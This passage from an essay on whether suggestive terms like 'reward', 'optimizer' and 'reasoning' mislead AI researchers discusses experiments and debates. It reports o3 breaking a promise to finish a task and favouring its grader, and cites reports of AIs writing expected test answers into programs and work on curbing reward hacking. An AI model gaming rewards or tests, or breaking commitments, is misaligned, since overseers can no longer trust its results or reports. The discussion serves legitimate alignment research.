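The forecast looks weaker than it did. By Turner's standard, a reward optimizer would give up the task to get the reward, and the promise test comes fairly close to testing for that. Before it was given any of the invented documents, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise in order to finish the task. After it was given documents stating that the grader would reward honesty, it usually gave up the task and kept the promise, even though the same documents stated that the leadership wanted the task done. Højmark and colleagues also cite a finding by Anthropic that weakening the representation of the grader inside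 its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behavior and lowered the reward it earned in training. Some of that reward apparently depended on representing the grader, unlike the reward of Turner's robot, which came from computations about trash.

But Turner's forecast was about a model's primary aim, and the 2022 essay had left language models for later analysis. The experiments don't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. They also don't cover the version of o3 that OpenAI released, after safety training, or test the last part of Cotra's argument. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program, and calls this misbehavior "still somewhat incoherent". Siding with the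 grader over a file-editing tool is far short of planning a coup, and whether the first tends to grow into the second is still an open question.

After moving to the research organization FAR AI, Turner co-wrote a paper on a related problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes confining what a model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that developers later remove. Its introduction says research suggests that such cheating could generalize to deception and sabotage. The paper doesn't retract Turner's earlier critique or comment on the o3 results. A model can learn to cheat as a narrow habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without ever representing its grader.

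### Goal-directed optimizers and dragons

The second dispute began with a footnote in which Turner found it weird that people say they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure what these are, and so plan to work on "deconfusion", that is, to clarify the concept. A commenter replied that being both worried and confused seemed reasonable, because the idea came from respectable academic theory and described some real things, but the theory still had open problems.

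In reply, Turner accepted the weak claim that AIs will act autonomously on tasks, and added that they can become long-horizon planners, especially if people train them to be. But Turner doesn't believe what he called the load-bearing claim, which is about internal structure. In classic alignment theory, the AI has a single objective covering the whole world and picks whatever action serves it best. Turner suggested replacing "goal-directed optimizer" with "worldview-421", a label that serves the same purpose as McDermott's G0034, to make clear that the theory might turn out to be irrelevant.

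The commenter then gave reasons for expecting such systems anyway. People may want to hand all their goal-directed thinking to something faster and more reliable than a brain, and competition may push them to do so before they are ready. Some developers are willing to build any kind of general AI, and might end up with an optimizer because it is the easiest kind to find by accident or because they copied human minds. Even if no single AI fits the description, a large system of people and AIs might.

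None of these reasons depends on the word "optimizer", but most of them support only the weak claim. Competition, for example, rewards systems that get things done, whatever their structure. Two further reasons, coherence and reflective stability, concern structure. The coherence argument starts from circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for each trade up, can pay three cents and end up with what they started with. Under standard assumptions, agents that avoid all such losses behave as if they were maximizing the expected value of a single utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score. This result describes an agent's choices and doesn't imply that any such function exists inside it. The commenter put only some weight on the coherence argument. Reflective stability means that a mind able to rewrite itself would choose to keep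 its present motivations. The commenter argued that maximizing a utility function is the only known arrangement that comes anywhere close to this.

Turner partly agreed. If a mind cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others, and its daydreams about dogs interrupt its work, it would get more of both by settling on a consistent way of trading them off. Over time it may therefore come to resemble a utility maximizer. But the mind would choose its utility function to serve what it already cares about, so it wouldn't pick one that would foreseeably fill half the universe with dog-like squiggles and half with diamond-like ones. The commenter answered that the mind might choose badly, that competition might force it to choose early, and that a utility function that suits the AI perfectly may still be terrible for people. The last answer seems the strongest, because the danger remains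 even if Turner's whole account of how the function arises is right.

Another commenter compared the people working on deconfusion to someone who points at a blank map and announces that a dragon lives there. Asked what a dragon is, they admit they have never seen one, but promise to think hard and list the likely subspecies. If pressed, they say that humans have some dragon-like features, and that other creatures will tend to become dragons because dragons are powerful. This fairly parodies the step from "such a thing would be powerful" to "such a thing will exist". It works less well against worries about how AI behaves, because AI agents already pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Someone who made a similar reply thought that "optimizer" added nothing to "goal-directed", and that being afraid of something you can't define seems less strange the more you know about it.

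The same reply also raised a possibility between Turner's two claims: an AI might consistently and effectively pursue goals that nobody trained or instructed it to pursue. This is stronger than acting autonomously on tasks, but it doesn't require a utility function or any other particular internal structure. Most arguments for danger arguably depend mainly on this claim, since a capable system that keeps working toward something its developers didn't want is hazardous whatever its structure. The claim can also be tested by observing what systems do. The o3 results are modest evidence for it, because the late versions departed from what developers wanted in a predictable direction. They are also some evidence for Turner's picture of minds that care about different things in different situations, because how strongly the grader influenced behavior varied from test to test. Højmark and colleagues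 therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs rather than of the model in general.

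## Whether names mislead people, and what to do about it

Turner's weaker claim, that suggestive names distort people's thinking, is about people rather than AI, so the way to test it is to change the words and see what people conclude. Researchers have tried this with members of the public. The evidence about AI researchers is less formal and comes mostly from examples and personal testimony.

### An experiment with the public

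*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it. The researchers asked people in the United States with no background in computer science or AI for their views before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, and others read about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix and Amazon.

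Each set of articles came in a human-like version and a neutral one. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the neutral version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers removed human-like wording by changing the verb, presenting the AI as a tool that people use, or both. For example, "AI is crafting content" could become "AI is being used to produce content". A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether a single sitting could change people's views at all. Of 900 responses, the researchers kept the 815 from people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

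One question, identical before and after, was whether AI is good or bad for society. These are the average answers on a five-point scale, where higher means better for society:

| Articles | People in group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 2.20 | 2.33 | +0.13 |
| Language models, neutral wording | 162 | 1.84 | 1.97 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 2.13 | 2.23 | +0.10 |
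| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | 190 | 2.05 | 2.09 | +0.05 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 |

The effect of wording is the difference between the changes in the two versions. It is zero for language models and about 0.05 for recommendation systems. The articles about danger had a much larger effect than the wording did.

The 13 measures covered questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. For each, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. With the two technologies combined, the results on 12 measures were roughly four to nine times more probable if wording had no effect than if it had one. The remaining measure, whether AI will be as good as human teachers, was inconclusive.

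These figures depend on the researchers' assumption that a real effect would typically be around half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved the assumed size, the number of measures with at least moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for language models, and from ten to three for recommendation systems. So the experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

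The articles' topic seems to have mattered more than their wording. Agreement that people might lose control of AI fell in every group, probably because the second set of questions described more extreme possibilities, such as being unable to turn an AI off. It fell by about 0.7 points among readers of articles about recommendation systems, by 0.3 to 0.4 among readers of articles about language models, and by only 0.14 among readers of articles about dangers. With human-like wording, the fall was slightly smaller for language models and slightly larger for recommendation systems.

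The experiment is a limited test of Turner's claim, partly because it excluded the people Turner is worried about. The neutral articles also kept terms such as "deep learning" and "AI", so the experiment mainly tested verbs and sentence structure rather than technical names. Participants didn't have to predict a trained model's goals, which is the judgment that the word "reward" is supposed to distort. Most of them also already used AI at least occasionally, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent conversation gives people a strong impression of a mind, even when they know they are talking to a computer. If so, a few human-like verbs in an article may add little to that impression. Hou and colleagues note that wording might matter more over months or years of exposure.

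### Wishful names for tests, and for "reasoning"

AI researchers do get that kind of exposure. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell pointed out that researchers give wishful names to tests as well as programs. By 2021, the best systems had outscored people on benchmarks with names such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the benchmarks tested only narrow versions of these skills, and systems could pass many of them with shortcuts, such as answering a "when" question by picking out the only date in the passage.

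Language models have improved enormously since then, so these examples no longer show what machines can't do. But they reveal a weakness in McDermott's challenge. A researcher who has to prove that G0034 carries out some part of understanding can cite its high score on a test of "language understanding", but the test's name contains the same loaded word that the challenge removed from the program.

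People often defend such language as mere shorthand. The scientists who built IBM's Watson knew that it didn't read as people do, and DeepMind's scientists knew that their Go program didn't literally think it would win. Mitchell replied that shorthand can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. Freire and colleagues likewise write that experts tend to use language that begs the question. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by measurements.

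Wishful mnemonics came up again in July 2026, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. The essay is about "reasoning" models and the intermediate text they generate, called a chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that the text makes models more accurate but objects to calling it "reasoning" or "thinking". Kambhampati's group argued against these terms in a position paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026.

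Some of the evidence comes from changing a model's intermediate text and checking whether its answers get worse. According to Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati's lab replaced correct intermediate text with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. The lab also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still got the right answer. Researchers at New York University had earlier shown that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. Another group found that 30% to 60% of the steps some open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. Kambhampati suspects that the text works rather like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

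Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He dismissed related criticisms from Apple researchers, attributing what they found to a training quirk that newer models don't have, and thinks discussing what the models can do is more productive. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics.

The word "reasoning" covers two claims here. The first is that the model can do work that people need to reason to do. Solving an open problem is very good evidence of that and seems enough to meet McDermott's demand for proof. The second is that the intermediate text records how the model reached its answer. A correct proof is little evidence for this, because the model could have found the proof in some other way. The experimental evidence against it is also limited, because results from smaller, open models may not apply to the best current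 ones, whose full chains of thought the leading companies keep private.

The evidence that o3 represents its grader comes partly from the model's written reasoning, and that part is weaker if such text is an unreliable record. The large difference in how often the model broke its promise remains as evidence.

Researchers can also lose track of their own caveats. The paper that popularized chains of thought left open whether a network that writes them is actually reasoning, but its title is *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call the general practice "glosslighting". A speaker, with or without intending to deceive, gives a familiar word a narrow technical meaning, benefits from its everyday associations, and can retreat to the technical meaning when challenged.

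Their examples include "alignment", which suggests moral harmony between AI and people. Engineers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match recorded preferences. Unlike most of the words on Turner's list, this name makes AI sound safer. LaCroix and colleagues argue that such language shapes public opinion and policy. Hou and colleagues' experiment is some evidence against an immediate effect on the public, but it didn't include policymakers or funders.

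### Who gets misled

In the discussion under *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner estimated having wasted about 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work, because of "word games". The commenter mesaoptimizer admitted confusing a loose concept with the training process dozens of times, and no longer endorses the term in the username. Both were admitting their own mistakes, which makes their reports more believable, but it's hard for people to know how they would have spent their time if the words had been different.

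Another commenter agreed that many people confidently predict doom on the basis of word games, but had seen much less confusion among senior safety researchers and people who had worked a lot with real models. Most of the confused conversations had involved very junior people, such as fellows of MATS, a training program for new alignment researchers. The commenter blamed the way the field recruits, with newcomers introducing even newer people to the subject and, having little time to explain, reducing detailed arguments to analogies and suggestive words. Greenblatt similarly thought the terms do little harm once someone has used them in enough technical work to detach them from their everyday meanings.

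Turner's own case suggests that technical training doesn't fully protect people, since Turner wrote a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning (though many of the 3,000 hours may have come before it was finished). mesaoptimizer was unsure how confused senior researchers are, but pointed out that everyone who defers to them will pick up any of these mistakes they have made.

Another objection was that it doesn't matter much if most people are confused. One commenter thought that only a handful of people understood the arguments for AI risk well enough to avoid being misled by names, but that a field's success depends far more on its best work than its average work. Collecting many examples of confused people can also unfairly discredit those who aren't confused. This seems a good reply to Turner's verdict that the alignment community had failed. It is a less convincing reason to ignore the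 problem, because the people who will do the best work later are newcomers now, and 3,000 hours is a lot for one of them to lose.

Testimony can't easily settle whether names mislead people, because people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about what counts as being misled. One commenter observed that an optimist about AI is likely to feel that the usual names push people toward false conclusions, while a pessimist may see the same connotations as helpful metaphors that people occasionally take too literally. Someone who expects future AIs to seek power will think "power-seeking" is accurate. Turner said he concluded that people were confused only after talking to them and noticing errors that matched their words, but a pessimist might have heard correct inferences in the same conversations. The dispute over "reasoning" raises the same problem. In both cases, experiments on the models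 are more likely to settle the dispute than further reports about who seems confused.

### Replacing "optimal"

Turner's remedy is to replace a loaded word, at least in private thought, with a phrase that spells out what it means. One suggested replacement for "optimal" is "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", which means roughly that further training no longer changes the model. Another describes a sequence of actions with the highest expected utility under the beliefs one attributes to somebody. Writing the phrases out at least makes it easy to see that they express different ideas and that neither matches the textbook definition of an optimal policy.

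One commenter objected that such long terms use up working memory and leave less room for new thoughts, so anyone who dislikes an existing word needs to invent a short replacement. Turner agreed that the phrases were impractical in conversation, but said that with practice the mind compresses each one into a single concept. If so, the compressed phrase is a short label again, and its user could stop checking what it stands for.

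Another commenter worried that the replacement phrases suggest an understanding nobody has. It is unclear whether a utility function is the right way to describe an agent, or how anyone could reliably attribute beliefs to one. Replacing "agent" with "trained by reinforcement learning" is precise, but it leaves out whatever people were trying to identify with the word. McDermott's descriptive name for a loop worked because the programmer knew what the loop did. For many words on Turner's list, a vague term may more honestly reflect what researchers know.

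Someone in the discussion also suggested saying "converged" instead of "optimal", as many people already did. Turner disliked this because it seemed to imply that training inevitably reaches the optimal policy, when it can get stuck at a worse one. A commenter replied that in mathematics, convergence means only that a process gets closer and closer to some limit, which needn't be the best or only one.

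The commenter's example was Newton's method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess. To solve x² = 1, the method replaces each guess x with (x + 1/x)/2. Starting from 2, the guesses (1.25, 1.025, ...) approach 1. Starting from −2, they approach −1. Both sequences converge, but only the first is useful to someone who wants the larger solution. Training can likewise settle on a good or a mediocre policy depending on where it starts.

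Turner accepted the correction. Someone added that a model may also keep alternating between several policies, in which case it hasn't converged. So "converged" is a good replacement when the writer means that training has settled, but not when the writer means that no better policy exists, because a policy can be optimal even if no training process would ever find it.

Turner had read an everyday connotation into a well-defined technical term while discussing that same mistake. The commenter who corrected Turner said that if even "converged" isn't good enough, the real problem is probably that people are "doofuses" and will remain so whatever word they have to use. That is a little too pessimistic, since only a few messages were needed to clear up the misunderstanding. But this was possible because "converged" has an agreed definition to appeal to, and a dispute over "agent" would be harder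 to settle that way.

### Judging arguments, or following an example

Some readers thought Turner should criticize arguments rather than words. One was confident that they used "expectation" to mean only a weighted average. If a model has a 20% chance of a reward of 10 and otherwise gets nothing, its expected reward is 2, whether or not the model anticipates anything. They didn't want to add a disclaimer every time or feel sneered at for using a standard term. On this view, if someone uses a word to reach a false conclusion, a critic can show the mistake by unpacking the word at that step. Until then, people should assume that the speaker isn't confused.

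Turner replied that loaded language is some evidence of bad reasoning but not proof, and said he generally criticized it only after noticing an actual mistake. His approach and the commenter's were therefore similar in practice. The commenter's rule is fairer to people who know what they mean, and it works well on a written argument such as Cotra's, where replacing "reward" exposes a particular gap. But it doesn't help with mistakes that nobody writes down. A researcher who chooses a project because of a misleading word may work on it for months before producing an argument that anyone can check, and Turner may have spent some of the hours he lost this way.

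A third approach is to follow one concrete example through the whole argument. The commenter who proposed this thought definitions were a poor test, because people usually define terms such as "optimization pressure" wrongly even when they use them sensibly. Suppose someone claims that unbounded optimization "wants to take over the world". Asked for an example, they describe a powerful AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible. It could use any extra resources to make more shoes, so it will try to get them. A skeptic can then ask whether anything like current AI would want shoes in that sense, or whether seizing the resources would have drawbacks that the example leaves out. Both people can see what they disagree about, which would be much harder if they had each replaced "optimization" with a very long phrase.

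Examples can contain loaded terms too, and this one relies heavily on "wants". Another commenter liked the approach in principle but had found that telling people to think of concrete examples doesn't work very well. Many supposedly concrete examples contain even more suggestive language than the original claim, and readers may mistake an accidental detail for the general point. For example, a reader could conclude from the shoe story that dangerous AIs will have one simple, silly goal, which the argument doesn't require.

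The same commenter thought that toy equations without the suggestive terms could help. In the two-action model of reinforcement learning, for example, a reader can follow every step without knowing that R stands for "reward", and can see that the calculation involves no desire for a large R. But language models, which are the systems people worry about, have been trained on text about rewards and the toy model has not, so the same conclusion may be false for them.
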